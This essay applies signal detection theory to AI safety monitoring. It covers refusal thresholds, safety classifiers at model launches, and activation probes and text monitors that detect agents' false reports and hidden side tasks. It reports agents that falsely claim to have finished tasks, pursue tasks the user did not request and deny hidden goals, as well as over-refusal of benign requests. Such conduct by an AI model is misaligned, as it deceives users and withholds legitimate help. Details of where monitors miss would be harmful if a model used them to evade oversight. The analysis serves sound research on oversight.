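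Under the expected-cost rule, someone who minds both errors equally should make this shift. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, they should require a likelihood ratio 99 times higher before reporting a target. But an airport or an AI company minds misses far more than false alarms, and its staff may be adjusting to the rarity of targets without giving enough weight to the harm of missing one.

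But some misses may have nothing to do with the threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Telling reviewers to flag on weaker evidence won't help them catch a problem in an output they hardly read.

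Most remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This also increased false alarms, so it seems to have lowered the searchers' threshold rather than improved their discrimination. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known positives to the stream did no better at catching targets than having two people screen each case.

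It is uncertain how well this carries over to people reading AI outputs. Caruso and colleagues point out that rarity can have the opposite effect when people classify items one at a time without feedback, because they tend to widen the category to include milder cases. Judging flagged outputs in a queue resembles that task at least as much as it resembles searching X-rayed luggage for a knife. Reviewers without feedback might therefore confirm too many flags rather than too few. A company can test this by planting outputs it already knows to be harmful or harmless in the queue and measuring how often reviewers misjudge each kind.

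### When nobody knows the cost of a miss

A common objection to the expected-cost rule is that nobody can quantify the harm of a catastrophe. If a missed output might help someone build a biological weapon, a claim that missing it is 1,000 or 100,000 times worse than a false alarm seems arbitrary. Another objection is that nobody knows how often AI systems misbehave and conceal it, so the formula lacks a base rate.

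The two unknowns, the cost of a miss and the base rate, have almost the same effect on the choice of threshold. Making misses ten times as costly changes the required ratio by almost the same factor as making harmful outputs ten times as common. The table shows both effects for a d′ of 3. The first column varies the cost of a miss with the base rate held at 1 in 10,000, and the second varies the base rate with the cost of a miss held at that of 1,000 false alarms.

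| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | or base rate | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.73 | 23% | 99% |

A hundredfold change in either quantity moves the threshold by ln(100)/3, or 1.54 standard deviations. Because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of each quantity, a rough estimate is much better than none. A tenfold error in an operator's estimate of the cost ratio around the middle of this range roughly doubles the total expected cost.

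Larger errors in the assumed cost ratio are serious. Suppose an operator assumes that a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms when it is really as bad as 100. The resulting threshold produces so many false alarms that the total cost would be lower with the detector switched off. Assuming 100 when the true figure is 10,000 leaves half the harmful outputs uncaught and makes the total cost about four times what it would be with the right threshold.

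The assumed costs and base rates matter more when the detector is weaker. With a d′ of 1.5, raising the cost of a miss from 100 to 10,000 times that of a false alarm lowers the best threshold by 3.07 standard deviations. Recall at that threshold rises from 1% to 77%, and the false-alarm rate rises from almost zero to 23%. People who disagree about costs would disagree about whether to use such a detector at all, whereas a better detector would narrow the practical difference between them.

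The objection about catastrophes is right that the formula can't supply the values. Neyman and Pearson made the same point in 1933. They compared the choice to a court's decision about whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and wrote that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". But any threshold implies a cost ratio, which anyone can calculate, even if the team never names one. If a safety team finds that its threshold implies a missed catastrophe is as bad as 85 false alarms, it will probably want to change the threshold.

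If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold for the detector with a d′ of 3 flags about half of all innocent outputs, and no company could run a service like that. This result is useful because it shows that no setting of this detector is acceptable. The sensible response is to find a better detector or remove the dangerous capability.

### When nobody knows the base rate

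The Neyman–Pearson rule needs no base rate, which is a good reason to use it for hidden misbehaviour. It holds the false-alarm rate to 1% whether the model deceives its users once in a thousand answers or never. But the operator can't use the rule to work out whether 1% is a sensible limit or what share of the flags will be real.

Another rule, designed for the worst case, picks the threshold at which the expected cost is the same for every base rate. For a d′ of 3 and a cost ratio of 1,000, that threshold flags about 60% of innocent outputs, because it guards against the possibility that most outputs are harmful. Almost any plausible guess about the base rate gives a more useful threshold.

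Measuring the base rate is better than guessing, but it takes a lot of data. If auditors check n randomly chosen outputs and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 checks with no harmful outputs. Safety testing before release requires similarly large samples. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many test prompts must all produce harmless outputs to give strong evidence that a model's harm rate is half of some feared level. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it takes 915 prompts for a feared rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. For the rarest and worst categories, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, Kaur describes the base rates as "contested and largely unmeasured".

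Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires an audit as well as a count of the monitor's flags. The monitor with 95% recall and 1% false alarms would flag about 10,094 of the million outputs if 100 were harmful, and 10,000 if none were. A false-alarm rate of 1.01% instead of 1% would produce about the same difference, and few operators know that rate so precisely. Auditors have to check the flagged outputs and a random sample of those that passed. This works only if they can recognise the misbehaviour, which is doubtful for a model that is hiding what it does. Developers can plant known examples to measure a monitor's recall, but this doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves on its own.

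## Refusals and safety filters in language models

Researchers can treat a language model's refusals as a detector's flags, even though no score or threshold is visible. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, answering it is a miss, and refusing a safe request is a false alarm. Companies can change how readily a model refuses by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. If the model refuses more unsafe requests under a new prompt, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything.

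### What a system prompt changes

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested these two explanations on 13 models with eight types of system prompt. Answer prompts told the model to be directly helpful, and Refuse prompts told it to put preventing harm ahead of completing the task. Clarify prompts asked it to check unclear intentions, and Evidence prompts told it not to guess. The other four covered issues such as conflicting instructions and safe alternatives. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a fallback for uncertain cases. Ten of the models received the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

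The table shows how strongly each factor affected discriminability and the criterion. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Type of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The criterion, c, ranged from 0.302 under Refuse prompts to 0.553 under Answer prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts. The clearest difference in d′ was between Answer prompts, at 2.46, and Evidence prompts, at 2.25. The formula for c halves its z-values, so the 0.251 difference in c must be doubled to compare it with the 0.21 difference in d′. On that common scale, the criterion moved about 2.4 times as far as d′.

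Even so, switching from Answer to Refuse prompts has a modest effect. At the average d′ of about 2.37, it would raise recall from 74% to 81% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 7%. Choosing a different language model matters far more. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the equal-width model predicts 56% recall for Llama-3.1-8B (d′ = 1.79) and 92% for Gemma-4-31B (d′ = 3.02).

The smaller effect on d′ varied in direction from model to model, so companies can't rely on it. A reliable increase from 2.25 to 2.46 would be valuable, because it would raise recall from 73% to 79% with no extra false alarms. The scoring may have caused some of the differences in d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as a non-refusal, so answering an unsafe request with a question counted as a miss. The Clarify and Evidence prompts both encourage such questions.

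Models also refused more readily when prompts were clearer, with c falling from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a fallback. Clarity may not be the cause, because most of the fallback versions add an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests, even in the Answer family, while the vague versions of those prompts don't mention refusing.

### How far to trust the measurements

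The three leading commercial models in the study, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt. Only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe. A model that refused all eight could still have a true recall as low as 68%, so these results can't be used to rank the three models. Opus 5.5 had a lower d′ than Gemma-4-31B, for example, but the two scores come from different sets of requests. The finding about prompts comes from the ten models with full data, among which the type of prompt had a partial η² of 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′.

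A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled more than two million responses without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 of the labels and agreed with 72 (69%). Most disagreements were about whether a response counted as "safe help", but calculating d′ requires only knowing whether a response was a refusal. The published breakdown implies that the person and Llama agreed on that for at least 91 of the 105. The remaining errors could still matter, because when false-alarm rates are around 5%, a few mislabelled responses in every hundred can change them a lot.

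Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 supports the same conclusion with much narrower margins of error. Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful and clearly benign requests in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the Claude.ai system prompt. The last two columns come from the equal-width formulas.

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Benign requests refused | d′ | c |
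|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Opus 5, Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Sonnet 5, no prompt | 96.67% | 0.59% | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| Fable 5, no prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Fable 5, Claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Both rates rose for every model, as they do when a threshold drops. Fable 5.1's hit rate also rose, from 94.67% to 99.53%, and its refusal rate for benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The changes in d′ were smaller and went in both directions, and the largest depends on a refusal rate of 0.01%, which is hard to measure. All the d′ values are higher than in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, probably because clear-cut requests are easier to tell apart. Anthropic also counted safe alternatives as successes.

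### Why temperature isn't a threshold

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, also resembles a threshold. The model gives each candidate word a score, s, and at temperature T chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Raising T gives unlikely words a better chance but never changes the order of the scores, so one might expect temperature to move the criterion without changing discriminability.

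Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three small models, 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures. The task was to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, using the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved as expected, from about −2.9 to −1.4. But the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 depending on the model and question set.

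Temperature changes the model's answers, so the detector scores a different set at each setting. One model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of answer probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate, rather than to a gain in knowledge.

The gain in discriminability is less certain than the change in criterion. For the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, the AUC on trivia rose from 0.74 to 0.81. But a version of d′ that allows for distributions of unequal width rose from 1.43 to 1.50, which implies an AUC of about 0.85 at both temperatures. Cacioli measured the AUC by joining operating points with straight lines, which may have made it too low, though grouping the scores differently gave similar results.

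The study is about factual answers, so it doesn't show how temperature affects refusals. But the widths were unequal in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which is a reason to be cautious about the equal-width formulas. If the widths are also unequal for refusals, a prompt that changed only the criterion would appear to change d′ as well, which could explain some of the small differences that Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

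### Three ways to cut false alarms

Companies also screen conversations with separate safety classifiers, whose scores and thresholds they control. When a company announces fewer false alarms, it may have raised the threshold, improved the score or narrowed what it counts as harmful.

Suppose a classifier with a d′ of 3 flags 5% of innocent requests and catches 91% of harmful ones. The company running it wants to cut the false alarm rate by 60%, to 2%. If it only raises the threshold, recall drops to 83%. To keep recall at 91%, it needs a classifier with a d′ of about 3.4.

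Narrowing the definition of a forbidden request changes which flags count as mistakes. A company's model might receive 100,000 requests, of which 100 ask for help with an attack, 900 ask the model to look for security flaws in some code, and the rest are ordinary. The company's rules at first forbid both attacks and searches for flaws, and its classifier flags 95 of the attack requests, 855 of the searches and 990 of the ordinary requests. The company then allows the searches and retrains the classifier to ignore them, and nothing else changes.

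| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,940 | 1,085 |
| False alarms by the old rules | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms by the new rules | 1,845 | 990 |
| Recall by the old rules | 95% | 9.5% |
| Recall by the new rules | 95% | 95% |

False alarms fell by 46% with no loss of recall when measured by the new rules, but when measured by the old rules, they didn't fall at all and recall collapsed. The new rules may well be better if searching for flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but that is a judgement about harm, and the classifier is no better than before at telling attacks from ordinary requests.

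### The wide margin at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, released the same day to a small group of organisations, is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the company tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

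Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this tuning as a "safety margin". The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, and some that have only a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, expecting to block more benign requests and miss fewer harmful ones. In signal detection terms, it chose a low threshold. The expected-cost rule supports that choice when misses could be catastrophic, especially since a false alarm here leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

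The 5% figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is only an upper limit on how often the classifiers interrupt harmless sessions, not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users. Suppose 3,000 of every 100,000 sessions are about biology, and the classifiers flag 2,900 of those and nothing else. The overall rate is 2.9%, but 97% of biology sessions trigger a fallback. At launch, Anthropic did send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Security researchers had similar trouble, and SC Media quotes one at IBM who complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post.

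Anthropic also published some evidence about recall. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known ways of disguising them. In Anthropic's own tests on offensive hacking tasks, which didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress. These results suggest high recall for clear attacks, but measurements at several thresholds would be needed to show how much narrower the margin could have been before recall fell.

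### A new cybersecurity classifier in July

The US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

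A lower threshold would also increase both correct flags and false alarms, but Anthropic trained a new classifier, so the scores probably changed too. The 99% is recall for one technique. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the new classifier separates harmful from benign requests better or worse than the old one without knowing its recall for other harmful requests and how much false alarms increased.

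It isn't clear that blocking this technique should count as a hit, because Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards block out of caution. A measure of recall for dangerous requests would exclude such cases.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, but allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth category, low-risk dual use, includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. The total number of false alarms depends heavily on whether those blocks are counted.

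Anthropic says that whether a high-risk use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authority. A hired security tester and a criminal could send the same request, and a classifier that reads only the text would give both the same score. Vetting users, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos, gives the company evidence that the text doesn't contain.

### Revised biology rules in August

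On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained it on new data based on those rules. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now trigger far fewer fallbacks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model.

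This update combined a narrower definition of what to block with a better score. At launch, Anthropic wanted the classifier to block almost all biology, so flagging a harmless question about someone's lab results counted as correct. The new rules excluded such questions. Anthropic also says the retrained classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would improve the score. Its diagram shows both changes as a single boundary moving towards the harmful end, which is also how it would show a higher threshold.

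On recall, the post says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. If the update lost no correct flags, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. But the 85% reduction doesn't show whether the update lost any. Suppose fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150, and both totals included the same 20 harmful requests. If the new classifier had caught only 5 of those 20, the total would have fallen to 135, a reduction of 86.5%.

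A classifier can also "generally trigger" while missing far more than it used to. If a classifier has a d′ of 3 and a threshold so low that it flags 90% of benign biology questions, raising the threshold until it flags 85% fewer of them lowers recall from almost 100% to 97%. The miss rate rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 35. Real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves that far into the tails, so the exact numbers mean little, but the example shows why Anthropic would need to publish a miss rate, especially for the most dangerous requests.

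### Fewer cybersecurity flags in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions per session for some users. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

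Part of the cut came from a narrower definition of what to block. Fable 5.1 now allows everyone to search for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic regards as mainly useful to defenders. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. The 60% figure doesn't separate the effect of this change from that of other changes.

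Another test in the system card helps separate the causes. Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The test covers work such as secure coding and fixing known flaws, which Anthropic already classed as benign in July, so the new permission can't explain the drop from Fable 5. It must come from a higher threshold, a better score or both.

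This time Anthropic published recall as well. It reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" an internal test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning that they caught all or nearly all of the examples. Fewer false alarms with no visible loss of recall is what a better score would produce, and I think — 

 though the evidence is thin — that a better score is the likeliest explanation.

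A company that tests only on obviously harmful requests, where recall is near 100%, can easily miss the recall it loses on subtler ones when it raises the threshold. Suppose the harmful requests in its test score an average of 5 standard deviations above innocent ones. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms from 5% to 2% would lower recall on that test only from 99.96% to 99.84%. For subtler requests that average 2 standard deviations above innocent ones, the same change would lower recall from 64% to 48%.

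Tests with a determined attacker are more informative, because the attacker looks for requests that the safeguards miss. In Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to misuse as Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan ran its own attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With only 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on them could still be as high as 3.7%. These tests measure the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they can't isolate the classifiers' recall.

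Anthropic says it chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. The comparison seems to be with Opus 5, so it doesn't show whether the threshold rose or fell after Fable 5. The September figures now describe an older model, since *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a newer version. Anthropic could separate the three causes between any two versions by running both classifiers on the same requests, including borderline ones, and publishing recall and false-alarm rates under both the old and new rules.

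## Detecting deception by models when few false alarms are allowed

A safety classifier can often recognise a harmful request from its wording, but a lie may read exactly like a true statement. For example, when an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) reports that it has deleted a user's old emails, the sentence is the same whether or not it deleted any. If there is a log of the agent's actions, a monitor can check the report against it. The monitor can also use a probe to look for signs of deception in the model's activations.

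### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each list has 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. With only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, and weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the score would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 = 3. The logistic function turns this score into an estimated probability of deception, here 95%. Researchers find the weights by logistic regression on labelled examples, without changing the language model.

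This gives one score per token, but a monitor needs one for a whole message or run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare several ways to combine the token scores, using probes that screen requests to Google's model for help with cyberattacks. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. If ten tokens out of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.05. The highest token score would be 5 regardless of the text's length, but a long innocent text is also more likely to contain a high-scoring token.

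Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues put the computation for their best probes at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model needs to read the same text. A company can therefore score every step its agents take, which makes false alarms the main constraint. If the agents take ten million steps a day, almost all of them innocent, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100,000 false alarms a day.

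*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39% to 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe runs. That share would be higher where unsafe runs are rarer than in those tests, as in the earlier example of 100 harmful outputs in a million.

### Measuring the left edge of the curve

A 1% limit on false alarms confines a detector to the leftmost hundredth of the ROC graph. Because the AUC averages recall across all false alarm rates, that strip can contribute at most 0.01 to it. Two detectors could differ in recall by almost 100 percentage points throughout the strip and still have AUCs only 0.01 apart.

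The most direct alternative to AUC is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. A tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of negative cases score above it, then measures the share of positive cases that score above it. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that antivirus companies favour this measure. It also illustrates how the detector with the higher AUC can do worse when false alarms must be rare.

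Another option is the partial AUC, the area under the curve between two chosen false-alarm rates. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) cites medical screening as a use for it, because screening tests need very low false-alarm rates. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average recall over that range, so a perfect detector scores 1. The partial AUC depends less on the exact position of one threshold, but an operator who will run a detector at a 1% false-alarm rate still needs to know its recall at that rate.

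### A probe with an AUC of 0.979

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents told users about everyday tasks, such as tidying an inbox or returning a purchase, with records of what the agents had done. A language model labelled a run as falsification if the agent made an explicit claim that the record contradicted. For example, one agent reported deleting every eligible email thread when it had deleted none.

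The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979. In the equal-width model, this AUC implies a d′ of 2.88 and therefore a recall of Φ(2.88 − 2.33), or 71%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table compares the model's predictions with the published results. The 95% intervals come from Wilson's formula.

| False-alarm rate | False claims caught | Recall | 95% interval | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
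| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 9–34% | 71% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 41–71% | 79% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91–100% | 89% |

The probe did much worse than predicted at 1% and better than predicted at 5%. The intervals are wide because there were only 37 positive cases, but none includes the prediction.

The real curve stays low at first and then climbs steeply. All 37 false claims scored above at least 95% of the innocent turns, but 30 of them scored below the top 1%. Most of their scores are therefore bunched just below those of a small group of innocent turns. In the unequal-width model, the first two rows imply that the false claims' scores are only about a quarter as spread out as the innocent ones. That estimate is rough, but it explains why tightening the false-alarm limit from 2% to 1% loses two-thirds of the detections.

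The low recall and the high AUC don't conflict. Joining the three published points and the corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of 0.978, almost exactly the published AUC. The partial AUC, restricted to false alarm rates between 0% and 5%, shows the problem more clearly. Average recall in that range is about 57% on the straight lines, compared with about 78% in the equal-width model.

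Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms per turn but recall per run. A run counts as caught if its highest token score exceeds the threshold, and the runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. An innocent run has as many chances to set off a false alarm, so the share of innocent runs flagged could be much higher than 1%. If false alarms on different turns were independent, 15% of innocent runs would be flagged at the strictest threshold and 56% at the loosest.

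That is probably too pessimistic. If false alarms were independent, the AUC for whole runs couldn't exceed about 0.82. If the published AUC of 0.979 compares the 37 positive runs with the 295 negative ones, as the counts suggest, then the strictest threshold flagged at most 7 of the 295, so the false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs. Publishing the share of negative runs flagged at each threshold would show whether they are.

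A second detector also checked for two subtler kinds of deception, concealment and evasive wording, and flagged a run if any of three probes exceeded its threshold. Its AUC was 0.943, and it caught 18%, 36% and 74% of 39 deceptive runs at the same three false-alarm rates. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 29 runs, eight fewer than the falsification probe caught alone, probably because false alarms from all three probes count toward the same limit, so each probe needs a stricter threshold.

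Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained these probes on its activations rather than those of the agents that made the claims. This can work when the transcript contains evidence against the claim, such as an error message from a failed deletion, but it can't detect information that was present only in the original agent's activations.

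### Similar AUCs, different recall

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on the activations of the models they monitored. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Half end with the model stating something it should believe is false, based on the transcript or common knowledge. They tested the probes on two agent benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where the aim is to detect the steps an agent takes once it has begun a hidden task that the user didn't request.

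After each step, the researchers added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The probe scored the activations once with the answer "No" filled in and once with "Yes", and the difference was the step's score. Subtracting cancels whatever the surrounding context adds to both scores.

They compared the probes with text monitors, language models that read an agent's messages and actions, but not its private reasoning, and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best probe and the best text monitor had similar AUCs, respectively 98.7% and 97.7% on SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% and 97.6% on BashArena.

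At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the BashArena probe caught 73% of the positive steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with the 97.6% AUC, caught 35%. The equal-width model predicts 72% for the probe but 68% for Haiku. Haiku must have given very high suspicion scores to a small share of innocent steps, much as the AgentDecept probe did to a few innocent turns. A 38-point gap in recall at every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1% would change the AUC by only 0.0038, which is close to the 0.004 difference between the two AUCs.

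The next table gives the recall of the best probe for each of the three largest agents on SHADE-Arena.

| Agent | 1% false alarms | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |

The design of the probe matters most at the strictest false-alarm limit. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe uses how activations vary together across tokens and layers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was 73%, compared with 22% for a small neural network applied to one token at a time, even though the AUCs of all the designs were within 0.05 of each other.

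Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probes outperformed every text monitor, but their figures show exceptions on SHADE-Arena. On Kimi K3's runs, the monitor GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of positive steps at just under 1% false alarms, slightly more than the best probe, and 92% at just under 5%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra's runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 84.8% at just under 5%, compared with 78.9% for the best probe, though neither monitor had a usable threshold at 1%. The probes' advantage was clearest for Qwen3.5-397B, where the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a Kimi K3 text monitor at 1% false alarms.

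On BashArena, GPT-6.1 Sol couldn't be used at a 1% false alarm rate. Depending on the agent, between 4.6% and 11.9% of innocent steps got the maximum score of 100 or led the provider to block the request, which the researchers treated as a maximum score. Even a threshold that flags only steps with the maximum score therefore flags more than 1% of innocent ones. The model's AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.96.

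These recall figures are all somewhat optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same innocent steps they used to test it, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. In a separate test of whether models' answers matched their beliefs, the researchers did choose thresholds in advance, setting them to flag 5% of honest examples held out from the training data. One of their two most complex probe designs then flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers on the larger models. On two of the smallest models, both designs flagged between 20% and 97%.

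The recall figures may also understate performance in one respect. Every step after the hidden task begins counts as positive, including steps that do only what the user asked, so failing to flag one of those steps counts as a miss.

### The same denial from two models

In one test from *Telling FIBS*, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. No text monitor could tell which, because the transcripts have the same structure and leave out the models' private reasoning. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false alarm rate.

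When positive and negative cases look identical to a detector, its recall must equal its false-alarm rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model that judged customer-support runs from the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The model flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often.

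The 94% comes from the easiest case that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied. Across eight models with different hidden goals, the same kind of probe had a median AUC of 0.91. With false alarms limited to 2%, it caught between 5% and 94% of the lies, with a median of 40%. The equal-width model predicts 43% from the median AUC. The researchers almost matched the probe with a simpler method. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and used the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score, which gave a median recall of 39%.

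An auditor who asks one model a few dozen questions can tolerate 3% false alarms and repeat any test that gives a suspicious result. That rate would be far too high for a probe that monitors millions of steps. Probes can also fail on deception unlike their training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes fail on falsehoods told in role-play.

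### From steps to whole runs

Most of the rates in *Telling FIBS* are per step, but an operator may stop a run or call in a reviewer as soon as any step is flagged. If each innocent step has a false-alarm rate f and the steps are independent, the chance that a run of n steps has no false alarm is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. So

share of innocent runs flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When f is 1% and there are 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.605, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other lengths and rates. Its last column shows the recall per step that the equal-width model predicts for a probe with an AUC of 0.98.

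| False-alarm rate per step | Runs of 16 steps flagged | Runs of 50 steps | Runs of 200 steps | Predicted recall per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 39% | 87% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 18% | 43% |
| 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 26% |

To flag only 1% of innocent 50-step runs, the operator has to limit false alarms to about 1 step in 5,000. At that threshold, the predicted recall is about a third of the recall at a 1% false alarm rate per step.

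The steps of a real run aren't independent. A run with an unusual but harmless task may set off many false alarms, while most other runs set off none. For 50-step runs with a 1% false alarm rate per step, the share of runs flagged could range from 1%, if every step of a flagged run is flagged, to 50%, if no run has more than one false alarm. The 39% calculated by assuming independence is a reasonable first estimate, but only run-level data can confirm it.

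Honest runs in the FIBS tests of Qwen3.5-397B averaged 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt 27% of the SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the BashArena runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. They had to ask a more specific question on BashArena, about a hidden side task, because the more general one produced too many false alarms on long runs. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may not be able to choose such a specific question.

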